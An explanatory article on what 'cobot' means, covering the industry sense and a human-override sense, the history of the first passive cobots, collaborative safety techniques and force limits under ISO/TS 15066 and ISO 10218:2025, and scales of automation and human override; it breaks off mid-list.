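# Cobots as robots a human can override, and how they differ from fully autonomous robots

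## What "cobot" means and what it is to override a robot

In ordinary industrial usage, a cobot (short for "collaborative robot") is a robot that can work close to people, usually without a fence. The typical cobot is a jointed arm, mounted on a fixed stand, that lifts a few kilograms at a time. It places parts for a person to assemble, applies glue, or holds a piece at the right angle for a welder. Conventional factory robots work behind barriers because a fast, heavy arm that cannot detect people can badly injure them.

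A less common usage defines a cobot by human control instead of closeness to people. Some discussions of robot ethics treat a cobot as a robot whose decisions a human supervisor can overrule while it works, and contrast it with a fully autonomous robot, whose decisions nobody can change in time. A robot can easily fit this override sense much better than the industry sense, which is based on closeness, or the reverse. A welding robot behind a fence is a cobot only in the override sense if a technician outside can redirect it in the middle of a job. An unfenced arm beside an assembler who can only press the emergency stop is fully a cobot in the industry sense but barely one in the override sense.

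### The first cobots

The word "cobot" was coined for machines that did not fit neatly as either robots a human can override or fully autonomous robots. In 1995 J. Edward Colgate and Michael Peshkin, mechanical engineers at Northwestern University, used a research grant from the General Motors Foundation to watch people build pickup trucks in Fort Wayne, Indiana. Workers there strained their backs fitting dashboards and heating units into truck cabs on a moving line, often at odd angles. The engineers wanted a machine that would guide the load while the worker kept hold of it, and first called it a "programmable constraint machine". According to Northwestern Engineering's *20 Years Later* (2016), they then offered $50 for a friendlier name, and Brent Gillespie, a postdoctoral researcher in the laboratory, won with "cobot". Colgate and colleagues defined it in 1996 as a "robotic device that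 manipulates objects in collaboration with a human operator", and *Assessing MSDs before Introduction of a Cobot* (2023) repeats that wording.

The definition leaves out that the device had no motor to move the load. Peshkin and Colgate (1996) explain in *"Cobots" work with people* that the person supplied all the motive power and the computer only steered. Their simplest version was a single free-rolling wheel under a handle. A small motor could swivel the wheel to point in a new direction but did not drive it forward. Because a wheel rolls easily along its own line and strongly resists being dragged sideways, the handle could move along only one line at any instant, and the computer chose that line.

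This gave the engineers two kinds of behaviour. In open space, a sensor under the handle measured the person's push and the computer swivelled the wheel to match, so the device felt like furniture on casters. At a "virtual surface", a boundary that exists only in software, the computer turned the wheel parallel to the boundary and held it there, so the person felt a hard, slippery, invisible wall. Pulling away from the wall restored free movement. The inventors compared a virtual surface to a draughtsman's straightedge, which helps a person draw a line faster and better because the hand can lean on it.

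The steering rules are short enough to give, and they show exactly who decided what. Suppose the wheel rolls at speed u while the computer swivels it at a rate ω. The load then accelerates sideways at uω. An ordinary object of mass M, pushed sideways with force F, would accelerate at F/M. To make the load respond like an ordinary object, the computer sets the two equal, which gives

ω = F / (Mu).

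To hold the load to a fixed curve whose radius at that point is r, it uses a different rule (before corrections for drift):

ω = u / r.

The second formula contains no term for the person's push. *Cobot Architecture* (Peshkin, Colgate and colleagues, 2001) states that in this "path mode" the software ignores the force the operator applies. The first formula breaks down when u is zero, so when someone pushes a resting cobot in a new direction, it hesitates noticeably while the wheel turns to that direction.

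Witaya Wannasuphoprasit, a graduate student at Northwestern, built a prototype called Scooter that extended the idea to loads that also have to face the right way. It was a low triangle with an in-line skate wheel at each corner. A rigid body on steered wheels can only turn about the point where the lines through their axles cross, so the computer had to keep all three lines meeting at one point. If the lines didn't meet, the wheels jammed, which the computer could use as a brake. Scooter could carry several hundred pounds, and people were comfortable walking it along at up to about 2 metres per second. In IndustryWeek's *Here Come the Cobots!*, Peshkin describes running into an invisible wall and finding yourself going in a new direction.

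Scooter could not start moving without a person. Peshkin and Colgate wrote that even "malevolent steering" by the computer could not set such a device in motion. If the worker let go, it could only coast on the momentum it already had.

In path mode, though, the computer decided where the load went, and the worker decided only whether and how fast it moved. A skate wheel withstands well over 100 pounds of sideways force, so the worker could slow down, back up or let go, but could not leave the path. General Motors built an industrial version for taking doors off freshly painted car bodies, and the division of control changed several times within that job. The worker steered freely while crossing the walkway. Close to the car, a virtual surface guided the machine to the correct place to grip the door. The door then came away along a fixed escape path, because the curved panels left few ways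 out that would not scratch the paint. Peshkin and Colgate (1999), in *Cobots*, call this arrangement "shared control" and present it as the main purpose of the invention, ahead of any gain in strength.

### How powered arms took over the name

Colgate told Northwestern Engineering that the inventors had considered using powerful motors but "decided it was too dangerous". *Cobot Architecture* calculates that moving a 150-kilogram load around a bend with a 30-centimetre radius at 2 metres per second takes a sideways force of 2,000 newtons. A robot that produced this force with motors would need about 4,000 watts, whereas a cobot gets it from the stiffness of its steering mechanism. The group did add one 200-watt motor to an overhead-rail cobot that went to Ford for testing, but the motor could help or hinder the worker's push only along the line the mechanism already allowed.

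Today's cobots move by themselves. *Industrial-grade collaborative robots for motor rehabilitation after stroke and spinal cord injury* describes them as fully motorised arms, such as Universal Robots' UR5e, that are sometimes indistinguishable from conventional industrial robots. Their distinguishing features are a light build, low speed and sensors that register contact. Scooter was safe because it had no power to move itself, whereas a modern arm's safety depends on hardware and software that limit how it uses its power.

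Haghighi, Cheraghi and colleagues (2025), in *A comprehensive review and bibliometric analysis on collaborative robotics for industry*, trace the same reversal, from passive devices to active industrial robots that people can guide by hand, that keep their distance from people, or that limit the force of a collision. They also screened 856 journal articles, published up to the end of 2022, with "cobot" or "collaborative robot" in the title, abstract or keywords. They excluded 121 that meant something else by the term, including 20 about robots, often drones or swarms, that cooperate only with one another. So roughly six papers in seven used the word in the industry sense or something close to it. The review doesn't count the override sense separately, and any papers that used it would have to be in the remainder.

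"Collaboration" has come to mean working together less closely. Scooter and its worker moved one load together. In most factories now, the arm and the worker share a space but do their tasks separately or in turn. The claim that the robot itself is collaborative has also weakened because, according to IEEE's *Collaborative robots*, collaboration is a property of the whole application, not of the arm alone.

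The word "autonomous" is also ambiguous. In 1999 Peshkin and Colgate distinguished cobots from "autonomous industrial robots", meaning robots that must be kept isolated from people. TechTarget's *What is a collaborative robot (cobot)?* draws a similar distinction and describes autonomous robots as hard-coded to repeat a single task. Such a robot is autonomous only in the sense that nobody works alongside it. It makes no choices, and a technician can usually stop it from outside the fence. A buyer who reads in a brochure that a machine is "a cobot, not an autonomous robot" therefore learns something about whether it must be fenced off from people, but not who can override it.

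### The override sense

No single text seems to have introduced the override sense of "cobot". It appears as an assumption in discussions of control and responsibility. The clearest related statement is a proposal for future machines by Sandini, Sciutti and Morasso (2024), in *Collaborative Robots with Cognitive Capabilities for Industry 4.0 and Beyond*. They argue that the cobots now on the market lack the cognitive abilities that real cooperation requires, and that adding current AI technology is not a promising way to supply them. They would build instead on research into how minds develop through having a body and interacting with others, and they call the resulting robots "CoCoBots".

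Normally, a CoCoBot and its human partner would each assess a situation themselves, then reach a joint decision by explaining themselves to each other. If they cannot agree, or if the organisation's top security levels declare an emergency, Sandini and colleagues would give the human side the final decision and responsibility for it.

This is close to the override sense, but not the same. The proposal defines the cobot on other grounds and then gives the human the last word in exceptional cases, whereas in the override sense a robot is a cobot because a human can overrule it. Sandini and colleagues also use "the human side" broadly. They place the final power "at the different levels of the organized structure", so the person who can overrule the robot might be a manager elsewhere in the building, and the worker next to it might have no such power.

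A popular article on the jobs website Recruiter.com, also titled *Cobots*, is much weaker evidence, but it shows a lay reader taking the word to raise a question about control. The article discusses whether Carnegie Mellon University's cobots, which have no limbs and ask people for help, can still be fully autonomous. It argues that asking for help need not rule out full autonomy, because a robot might ask for help it could do without, much as a child who can tie its own shoelaces may still ask someone else to do it. That seems right, and it means we can't infer that people can overrule a robot just because it consults them.

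The philosopher Tom Sorell, writing in 2022 about cobots in the industry sense, observed that the human does not control the cobot, and so their relationship is not exactly that of a user and a tool. This conflicts with the association between cobots and human control. People speak of "collaboration" partly to acknowledge that the robot works on its own within a shared process. Sorell also held that disagreement, which can arise in any human partnership, is impossible with a cobot.

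Sorell and the CoCoBot proposal are less opposed than they look. Sorell was describing arms that companies already sell, which can't disagree with anyone. Sandini and colleagues are prescribing who should have the final say when a person and a robot capable of disagreeing do disagree. A person who is "not in control" can still intervene, because the arms on sale have an emergency stop that someone nearby can use without ever having steered the arm. But the remark does show that the label "cobot" doesn't guarantee human control, since someone who works next to a cobot in the industry sense may have very little say over what it does.

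### Override, stop, supervisor, full autonomy

To override a robot is to replace, cancel or correct one of its decisions while it is operating. Suppose a sorting arm is about to drop a cracked casing into the bin for good parts, and a worker redirects the casing to the scrap bin while the arm keeps working. That is an override. Reprogramming the arm overnight would not be one, because it would come too late to change where that casing went.

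A stop is the weakest override because it halts the robot's motion without telling the robot what to do instead. *Towards an effective transnational regulation of AI* (Gervais, 2021) defines the related "kill switch" as a hardware or software mechanism that interrupts a machine's processes, temporarily or permanently, and argues that such switches are necessary but far from sufficient. A stop may not be enough if a robot arm has trapped someone's hand against a bench, because the hand may stay trapped until the arm backs away. A protective stop is not an override, because the robot's own safety system triggers it, for example when it registers contact, without a human decision.

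The supervisor is the person who has both the authority and the means to override the robot. A shift technician is a supervisor if they hold the arm's handheld controller and their employer allows them to change the task. A visitor within reach of the emergency button has some of the means but perhaps no authority. A plant manager has the authority but can't override the robot without a connection to it.

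"Fully autonomous" needs the most care, because writers use "autonomous" in incompatible ways. *Robots and humans as co-workers?* (2015) quotes a definition under which human operators supervise every autonomous system at some level, but also describes systems that select their own behaviour without operators interfering. Arguments in the debate over responsibility tend towards the second picture. *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* notes that they portray robots as not under any particular person's control. Autonomy comes in degrees, and at the far end a fully autonomous robot chooses and carries out its actions with no human able to change them in time.

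A human can override a robot only if the command arrives in time to change what the robot does. Engineers on Earth have the authority to command a spacecraft landing on Mars, but their radio signals take minutes to arrive, and the spacecraft would already be on the ground by the time a correction reached it. The spacecraft adjusts its own descent, and during that time it is fully autonomous despite the engineers' authority.

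## How to read the word "collaborative" on a robot

A manufacturer that labels a factory robot "collaborative" is using the industry sense of "cobot". For most of the past decade, ISO/TS 15066:2016, a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), was the reference for how such a robot should behave near people. It gave detailed requirements for four techniques already recognised in ISO 10218, ISO's main safety standard for industrial robots, and an installation could use one or more of them. Three only protect the person's body, while the other, hand guiding, gives the person some control over what the robot does.

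### The four techniques

The simplest technique is the monitored stop. EU-OSHA, the European Union's workplace health and safety agency, describes an arm that runs its program alone until someone enters the shared workspace. The arm then halts with its power still on, and the control system checks that it stays still. The person can fit a part by hand, and the arm resumes its task when they leave, so the two never move in the space at the same time. The main advantage is that work restarts quickly. *Demystifying Collaborative Industrial Robots* (2020), a position paper from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, says that shutting off the power and securing a cell before anyone enters can cost up to thousands of dollars per minute of downtime.

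In hand guiding, the operator steers the arm with a guidance device, such as a joystick or a set of buttons, that has an emergency stop. The arm must not move on its own during this time, and the control system still limits its speed and position. If the operator lets go of the device, the arm stops. The arm can return to its program once the operator has left the space.

Speed and separation monitoring lets the person and the arm move at the same time, as long as they stay apart. Laser scanners, depth cameras or radar track the person's position. The control system calculates a safe distance based on how fast both are moving, how quickly the controls and brakes respond, and how accurate the sensors are. If the person comes closer than that, the system triggers a protective stop. A slower arm needs less distance, so the system can slow the arm in steps as the person approaches. *When Is a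 Robot a Cobot?* (Guertler, Tomidei and colleagues, 2023) describes a floor divided into coloured areas. The arm runs at full speed while the person is in the green area, slows down when they enter the yellow, and slows further or blocks certain movements when they reach the red. Some systems steer the arm around the person instead of stopping it.

Power and force limiting lets the person and the arm work close enough that they may touch. The arm has soft surfaces and no sharp edges, and its sensors detect contact and stop the arm before the force or pressure exceeds a set limit. The arm may then back away so that a trapped person can get free. EU-OSHA notes that this technique usually stops the arm only after contact, so the arm's movements should also be predictable enough for people to keep out of its way.

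Gardner Business Media's *Four Levels of Collaborative Robotics* presents the robot maker Nachi's version of these techniques as "levels" of collaboration, by analogy with the levels of autonomy in cars. The person doesn't gain influence at each level, though the analogy suggests it. Someone working beside a force-limited arm has no more control over its task than someone who walks into a cell and makes the arm halt. In both cases a safety system reacts to where the person's body is, and the program determines everything else. A worker who saw the arm about to make a mistake could stop it by stepping into the scanner's field, but when the worker stepped out, the arm could carry on with the same mistake.

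EU-OSHA requires an emergency stop at every collaborative workplace, and the operator must be able to halt the robot with a single action. So a worker at a properly built installation can expect the weakest kind of override, whichever collaborative technique the robot uses. Hand guiding offers more, because the person chooses where the tool goes. But many arms offer it as a way to program a task before production starts, and a brochure that lists "hand guiding" may mean only that. The worker has control during the job only if they can take hold of the arm partway through and move it somewhere else.

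The techniques also make the word "autonomous" more confusing. EU-OSHA calls operation autonomous when the robot runs a programmed task with nobody in the safeguarded space, and treats the switch between autonomous and collaborative operation as critical to safety. But it also describes the arm as moving autonomously beside the person under the last two techniques. The same arm can therefore switch between autonomous and collaborative operation within a minute, or be both at once.

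### How hard the arm may press

For power and force limiting, ISO/TS 15066:2016 set separate limits for different parts of the body. A robot that trapped someone's hand or fingers against a fixed object could press with at most 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms. A brief knock that left the hand free to recoil could reach 280 newtons. The limit for a trapped face was 65 newtons, and the specification gave no allowance for a moving blow to the face.

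There were limits on pressure too, because the same force does more damage on a smaller area. The limit for the back of a trapped hand was about 190 newtons per square centimetre. Researchers derived the pressure figures by pressing on volunteers until they began to feel pain, so the limits are about pain more than serious injury.

The specification converted a force limit into a speed limit by treating the struck body part as a spring. At the moment of greatest compression, the spring has absorbed the energy of the collision:

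½μv² = F² / (2k), so v = F / √(μk).

Here v is the highest permitted speed of the robot relative to the person, F is the force limit and k is the stiffness of the body part. μ is m₁m₂ / (m₁ + m₂), where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two colliding bodies.

Suppose an arm has 16 kilograms of moving parts and carries 2 kilograms. The specification counted half the moving parts plus the load, which gives 10 kilograms. It treated a free hand as 0.6 kilograms with a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, so a force limit of 280 newtons allowed about 1.4 metres per second. The chest had the same force limit but was treated as 40 kilograms with a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, which lowered the permitted speed to about 0.6 metres per second. An arm moving at a safe speed for contact with hands could therefore be moving more than twice as fast as it should at chest height.

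These calculations assume blunt contact, and they don't replace measurement. According to EU-OSHA's account of power and force limiting, a risk assessment must determine and verify the limits for the specific workplace.

### One arm with foam and with a blade

Suppose the arm picks up a block of packing foam and presses it against the back of a worker's hand with the full 140 newtons. If the foam touches 20 square centimetres of skin, the pressure is 7 newtons per square centimetre, far below the limit.

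The next day someone replaces the foam gripper with a blade to trim the same blocks. The blade's edge touches the hand along 2 centimetres and is a tenth of a millimetre wide, so the contact area is 0.02 square centimetres. A push of 10 newtons now produces 500 newtons per square centimetre, more than twice the limit for the back of the hand. If the installer left the arm's threshold at 140 newtons, the arm would not stop, because the force is far below that threshold.

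The same arm, with the same sensors, can be safe in one application and unsafe in another, depending on the tool it holds and the part it carries. According to IFR's 2020 paper, a process in which a safe cobot (in the industry sense) holds a sharp tool is unsafe however slowly the arm moves. Guertler and colleagues add that an open blade remains dangerous even when the robot is switched off. IFR also says that an arm carrying sheet metal with sharp edges needs some form of fencing, even if the arm stops on contact.

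A fence around the arm would make the trimming job safer, but it would end any collaboration, even though the maker's catalogue would still list the arm as a cobot.

### What ISO 10218:2025 changed

The terms in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 reflect this point. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2, published in February 2025 (ISO, 2025), covers what an integrator builds with it. Roberta Nelson Shea, who led the introduction of the 2016 specification and now works for the cobot maker Universal Robots, explains the terms in *Warning! Explicit Content* (Nelson Shea, 2025). She writes that a "robot application" comprises the tool on the end of the arm, the intended use, the task program and the workpiece. A "robot cell" is that application with safeguards to protect people, and it need not have a fence.

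Part 2 does not use the term "collaborative robot". The trade magazine Packaging News reproduces the passage that explains why: "Only the application can be developed, verified, and validated as a collaborative application." Validating an installation means showing that it meets its requirements in its intended use. Nobody can do that for a bare arm, because the pressure on a worker's hand depends on the attached tool, which the arm's maker may never have seen.

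EU-OSHA gives the definition that replaces the old term. A collaborative application contains at least one collaborative task, which is a part of the robot's sequence in which the robot application and the operator are both within the same safeguarded space. An application can meet this definition without the robot and operator touching, and without the operator having any control over the task beyond the power to stop it.

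The new edition also incorporates the requirements of ISO/TS 15066, including the contact limits and the procedures for measuring them. But ISO's page for Part 2 still lists that 2016 specification as a complementary document, and Nelson Shea expects the specification to become a separate standard eventually. She also expects ISO to withdraw the 2011 edition in spring 2027, so a buyer in late 2026 may well receive paperwork that cites the older documents.

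Singh (2026), in *Cobots vs Industrial Robots*, reports that the 2025 edition recognises three collaborative methods and has removed the monitored stop, but EU-OSHA still lists it. Removing it makes some sense, since a stationary robot isn't really collaborating. But a worker who steps into the cell needs the arm to halt and stay halted, so the function is useful whether or not it is classed as collaborative.

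For makers, the larger change is that the requirements are more detailed. Nelson Shea counts more than 20 required safety functions in Part 1, where the 2011 edition had only a few. The American National Standards Institute's summary, *ISO 10218-1:2025*, lists a new test method for the maximum force of one class of robot, and new cybersecurity requirements. A maker can therefore still document much about the arm, such as how hard it can push, without calling it collaborative.

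The United States adopted the new text as R15.06-2025. van der Hoeven (2025), in *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, reports that the standard discourages the word "cobot" and uses "collaborative application" instead. Even so, Bill Edwards, vice chair of the American drafting subcommittee, has "collaborative robotics" in his job title at the robot maker Yaskawa Motoman, where he is a senior manager.

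Part 2 excludes medical and military robots, household products, and service robots in places open to the public. It also leaves out the hazards of movement when an integrator mounts an arm on a mobile platform. A hospital or restaurant robot sold as a "cobot" may be safe, but this standard can't be used to support the label.

Inside the factory, the requirements apply to whoever integrates the robot, including the person who swapped the foam gripper for a blade. Nelson Shea warns that many companies buy an arm, assemble the installation themselves, and assume that Part 2 applies to somebody else.

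### How closely people and cobots work

Besides the four safety techniques, the industry has a scale for how closely people and robots work together. Plastics Machinery & Manufacturing summarises the four levels that IFR set out in 2020. In coexistence, the person and robot have separate workspaces with no fence between them. In sequential collaboration, they share a workspace and take turns. In cooperation, they work on the same part at the same time, both moving. In responsive collaboration, the robot also adjusts to the person's movements as they happen, for example by turning its gripper to match the angle at which a worker holds out a part.

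At the fourth level, a responsive robot reacts to the person but chooses its own response, which the worker may have no way to reject. The worker may therefore have less control than the word "responsive" suggests. IFR's 2020 paper also describes a safety problem: a robot that adapts is less predictable, so the user must make sure that its whole possible range of motion is safe. IFR did not expect such robots soon in most factories, where taking turns was still the most common arrangement.

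Different sources use the same name for different levels. *Guidelines for safe collaborative robot design and implementation*, from the New South Wales workplace safety regulator SafeWork NSW, uses "cooperation" for work on the same task at different times. IFR uses it for work at the same time. An investigator who finds "cooperative operation" in a risk assessment can't tell from the phrase whether the arm was supposed to be moving when the worker reached in.

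Annual sales of cobots in the industry sense grew sixfold in eight years, from 11,000 in 2017, according to IFR, to about 66,000 in 2025, according to Singh. Cobots made up 4.8% of new industrial robots in 2019, or about 18,000 machines. Their share reached 10.5% in 2023, according to IFR's *How Robots Work Alongside Humans*, but has risen only slightly since, to 11% of some 603,000 robots in 2025, by Singh's figures. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) also puts that total above 600,000.

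These figures are counts of arms and tell us little about how people use them. IFR's robot statistics come largely from suppliers, and IFR accepts shipments in place of installations, so a robot may be counted while still in a warehouse (Müller, 2025, *World Robotics 2025*). IFR also notes that many buyers use cobots where no direct interaction with people is necessary. Conversely, a conventional arm with laser scanners or safety mats can be part of a collaborative application even though it isn't sold as a cobot. The number of collaborative applications could therefore be well above or below the number of cobots sold.

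Figures from workers are scarcer. EU-OSHA cites a 2024 European survey in which 10% of respondents in industry reported cobots at their workplace. It also cites its own survey, which associates cobots with more intense work, more surveillance and less autonomy for workers. This doesn't show that cobots are the cause, since employers who buy them may run their factories differently in other ways. But it doesn't support the idea that a "collaborative" robot gives workers more control.

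### A grid that separates closeness from autonomy

Guertler and colleagues kept the word and tried to define it better. After reviewing existing definitions and interviewing 15 people in Australia who made, sold, installed, used or studied cobots, they defined a cobot as a robot that can interact safely with people, close in space and time, on shared tasks. Their definition adds that this is "enabled through environment sensing and autonomous decision making". It therefore treats autonomy as part of what makes a robot a cobot, whereas the override sense contrasts the two.

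Their taxonomy has two dimensions, the level of interaction with people and the level of autonomy. These are some of the examples they place in it:

| | Physically separated | Coexistence | Cooperation | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | Autonomous drone | Roomba vacuum cleaner | Burro farm robot | Moxi hospital robot |
| Semi-autonomous, with user input | Mars rover | Flippy 2 kitchen robot | botHUB serving robot | Lely Astronaut milking robot |
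| Active, guided or programmed by a human | Traditional factory robot | Justus security robot | Telepresence robot | Exoskeleton |
| Passive, guided or programmed by a human | Advanced fail-safe | Passive gripper holding parts | Device that takes and holds objects | Colgate's original cobot |

Broadly, the machines in the two right-hand columns count as cobots and the others as robots. The grid is useful because it separates closeness from autonomy. Moxi and the 1996 cobot both work in close contact with people but are at opposite ends of the autonomy scale. Under the grid, robots that merely coexist with people are not cobots, although most of the interviewees said they used their cobots for coexistence or cooperation and did not consider the work collaborative.

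The definition and the grid don't fit together perfectly, since a device that only holds an object in place makes no autonomous decisions but still appears in a cobot column. A more serious limitation for anyone interested in overrides is that the rows show who normally guides the machine, but not whether a person could step in. Moxi would stay in the same cell whether or not the hospital gave a nurse a button to cancel its current errand. So "fully autonomous" in this taxonomy means that the robot needs no input, which is a much weaker claim than that no human can change its actions in time.

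### Whether to drop the word

Rosanne Jessop, managing director in Australia and New Zealand of the automation firm Pilz, told Packaging News that the term "collaborative robot" should be dropped. She argued that the same robot can stand in a fenced cell or in an open space, and only the surroundings change. People also work close to plenty of other machines that nobody calls collaborative.

The argument is right about safety but understates the differences between arms. An integrator told Guertler and colleagues about seeing conventional industrial robots hit conveyors and bend them before stopping. A light arm that senses contact is a better starting point for work near people, and buyers have good reason to want a name for it. Add-on pads that stop a conventional arm on contact reduce the difference, but someone has to fit them and check that the arm can stop quickly enough.

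The interviews also contain the best evidence that the word misleads. A senior manager who was considering buying a cobot told the researchers that "you don't have to worry about the risks with cobots". A supplier said that selling a collaborative robot does not make the application collaborative. The researchers interviewed a small sample in one country in 2021 and did not count injuries. The interviews show that an intelligent buyer can draw the wrong conclusion from the label, but not how often that happens or how many people are hurt as a result. The blade example supports the standards writers' case more strongly, because it holds no matter how carefully buyers read.

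Makers have kept using the word regardless. In November 2026, photo captions on IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) page still used "cobot" or "collaborative robot" for machines from FANUC, ABB, Yaskawa, Omron and Universal Robots. Market analysts also still treat cobots as a category, as in Industrial Technology's *Cobot shipments will more than double by 2030*.

Their reasons have little to do with collaboration. The IFR argues that cobots suit small firms without engineers because they are easy to program, adapt quickly to new jobs and usually need no fence. Guertler and colleagues' interviewees gave similar reasons, and also mentioned the lower price and the floor space saved. The word "cobot" is used to market these practical advantages, most of which are real. "Power- and force-limited arm" would be a more accurate name, but a small manufacturer wouldn't learn from it that existing staff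 could set up the robot.

The promise that cobots don't need fences is the least trustworthy. IFR writes that cobots "most often require no additional safety measures", but in its 2020 paper it insists on a risk assessment of the entire application, including the cabling and lighting. Both can be true if most jobs involve blunt tools and light parts, but a buyer can't know that a particular job is one of them until someone has done the assessment.

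It seems sensible to keep "cobot" as a loose catalogue term for a light, force-limited arm and not to rely on it in a safety file. A buyer assessing a finished installation can ask for the handbook that Part 2 requires, which Nelson Shea says should explain the whole cell, its intended use and the limits of its motion. Workers need to know which technique is active where they stand, because they need different habits around an arm that stops when they approach than around one that stops only when it hits them. After an accident, an investigator needs to know which technique was active at the moment of contact, and which tool and part the arm was holding.

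## How to place a robot between human control and full autonomy

Words like "cobot" and "autonomous" describe a whole machine, but a person overrides one decision at a time. A worker may be able to send a cracked casing to the scrap bin but have no say over how fast the arm swings. A robot is therefore best classified by looking at a single decision at a single moment, such as which bin the casing goes into while the arm is carrying it. The classification depends on how much of that decision the machine makes by itself and whether anyone can still change it.

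### Ten levels of automation

The best-known scale for the machine's share of a decision comes from underwater work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control the arms and sensors of remotely operated undersea vehicles, and set out ten ways to divide the work between an operator and a computer. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, reworded the scale, and their version runs roughly as follows:

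| Level | What the computer does | What the human can do about the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Takes it or picks another |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the human agrees | **Approves** |
| 6 | Announces an action, waits a limited time, then acts | **Vetoes** |
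| 7 | Acts, then always reports | **Only learns of it afterwards** |
| 8 | Acts, then reports if asked | Only learns of it by asking |
| 9 | Acts, then reports if its own program calls for a report | May never learn of it |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the human | Nothing |

If the operator isn't paying attention, a level 5 machine waits for approval, while a level 6 machine goes ahead because no one has vetoed the action. A factory might prefer the veto because the line keeps running, but the operator's control then depends heavily on how long they have to use it. The 1978 wording gave the operator plenty of time to stop the action, while the 2000 wording allows only a restricted time. Level 6 covers both a two-second window and a two-hour window.

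From level 7 upwards, the human at best finds out afterwards, too late for the current casing, though the information may help with the next one. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in how much the human learns. Yet an arm that acts first and reports later may still have a button that a worker can press halfway through the movement. The scale doesn't account for that button because it covers only the exchanges between human and computer before and after an action.

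### Four ratings instead of one

Parasuraman and colleagues also proposed replacing each machine's single number with separate ratings for four functions, which are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Each function can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and the ten levels above fit mainly the last two functions.

When a person steers a home robot through a virtual-reality headset, the robot's cameras gather images automatically, the person interprets them and decides what to do, and software turns the person's gestures into joint movements. An arm that repeats a fixed program moves without help, but it senses very little, and a programmer made its decisions in advance. Someone could call both machines "semi-autonomous", but a supervisor couldn't tell from that word which tasks each machine does itself and which ones people do.

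The separate ratings also show where an override might fail. Suppose the sorting arm's camera can't pick up hairline cracks. A supervisor who watches the same camera feed will miss the cracks too and approve its bad decisions. The supervisor needs another way to inspect the casing, because a stronger veto won't make the cracks visible.

Parasuraman and colleagues say levels of automation should be chosen carefully because automation changes what people do instead of simply replacing them, and can give them new coordination work. So a factory that automates another function also has to check what is left for the operator to do.

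### In, on and out of the loop

A shorter scale has three categories, based on the human's role in the "loop", the cycle in which a machine senses, decides, acts and senses again. A human is in the loop if the machine cannot complete the cycle without them, as at levels 1 to 5. They are on the loop if the cycle runs by itself while they watch and can intervene, and out of the loop if it runs by itself and nobody can intervene before the action takes effect.

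People use phrases such as "in the loop" loosely. An example comes from the replies that seven driverless-vehicle companies gave US Senator Edward Markey in early 2026, when he asked about the staff who help their vehicles remotely. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the truck company Aurora's remote specialists to the dispatchers who advise human drivers. The truck acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. Zoox's letter, in the same set of replies, describes a similar arrangement for robotaxis but says that its remote staff are not "in the loop" until a vehicle sends a request. They then suggest a path, and the vehicle's software determines whether to follow it. By the usual definition, the staff are not in the loop even then, because they don't approve the vehicle's actions.

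Zoox also writes that its staff monitor the fleet, but monitoring puts them on the loop only if they can intervene.

"Out of the loop" also has an everyday meaning, which is that someone has lost track of what is going on. An operator with a working stop button can be out of the loop in that sense. When the phrase appears in a manual or an accident report, it helps to check whether the person lacked the power to intervene or lacked information.

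### Acting alone and being open to override are separate properties

Both the ten levels and the human-in-the-loop terms put human control at one end and autonomy at the other, which implies that a machine can gain one only by losing the other. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of a US aviation design standard, defines automation more narrowly, as a device independently carrying out a function that a human used to perform. This definition does not specify whether a human can interrupt the device.

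These are two different questions. To learn whether a robot acts without human input, find out what happens when the person does nothing. To learn whether it is open to override, find out what happens when the person does something. The answer to one doesn't settle the other, and all four combinations exist:

| | A human can change the action in time | No human can change the action in time |
|---|---|---|
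| **Needs human input to act** | An arm that an operator guides by hand and can steer elsewhere | A nailing robot that fires when a worker pulls the trigger |
| **Acts without human input** | A welding robot that a technician can redirect during the job | A driverless taxi braking to avoid a collision |

The nailing robot does nothing on its own, but nobody can take back a nail once the robot has fired it. The original cobot was partly similar in path mode, where the worker could override its speed but not its direction. This is another reason to classify individual decisions instead of whole machines.

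"Fully autonomous", as defined at the start, applies only to the bottom right cell. Many brochures use it for the whole bottom row.

The distinction also applies to driverless cars. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff help their vehicles, and argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. That is true if autonomy means needing no input, but how often a car gets help doesn't show whether a human can override it. A car that requests advice a hundred times a day but can reject all of it is no easier to override than one that never requests any.

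In practice, the two properties affect each other through staffing. Waymo's letter to Markey says the company has more than 3,000 cars and about 70 remote agents on duty at any time, or about one agent for every 43 cars. Not every car is on the road at once, but the agents clearly can't watch them all, and Waymo writes that they don't try to. The arrangement is affordable only because the cars need so little help. Waymo could in principle give every car its own remote observer with a brake pedal without changing how the car drives itself, but the company would lose much of the saving from removing the driver. So a robot that works alone can remain open to override, but its owner has less and less reason to pay someone to be there. The people who remain may have what the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) calls "very high levels of responsibility and very little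 to do".

### Why a stop button is not enough

A stop button is not enough to make a robot a cobot in the override sense. ISO 10218 requires every industrial robot to have an emergency stop, so by that test every robot on a factory floor would be a cobot, including welding robots that work behind fences.

A more useful threshold is whether the supervisor can replace the robot's decision with another, as the worker who redirects the cracked casing does. Stopping the robot does not meet this threshold, though it may be all a worker needs to do if the arm is about to hit a colleague.

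Stopping is dangerous for some machines, such as a car in a fast lane, so driverless-vehicle companies describe pulling over as the fallback. Waymo has also built a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move at 2 miles per hour out of a traffic lane and onto the shoulder. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training, but Waymo's decision to build it suggests that stopping alone would not resolve every situation.

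### Five questions to ask of a machine

After choosing a decision and checking whether the robot would act on it without human input, an assessor can ask:

1. **Who may override it?** The answer should be a person or a role with both the authority and the means. "The operator" is too vague if one person stands beside the robot and another has the login.
2. **Which decisions?** Changing a robot's destination is different from changing its grip.
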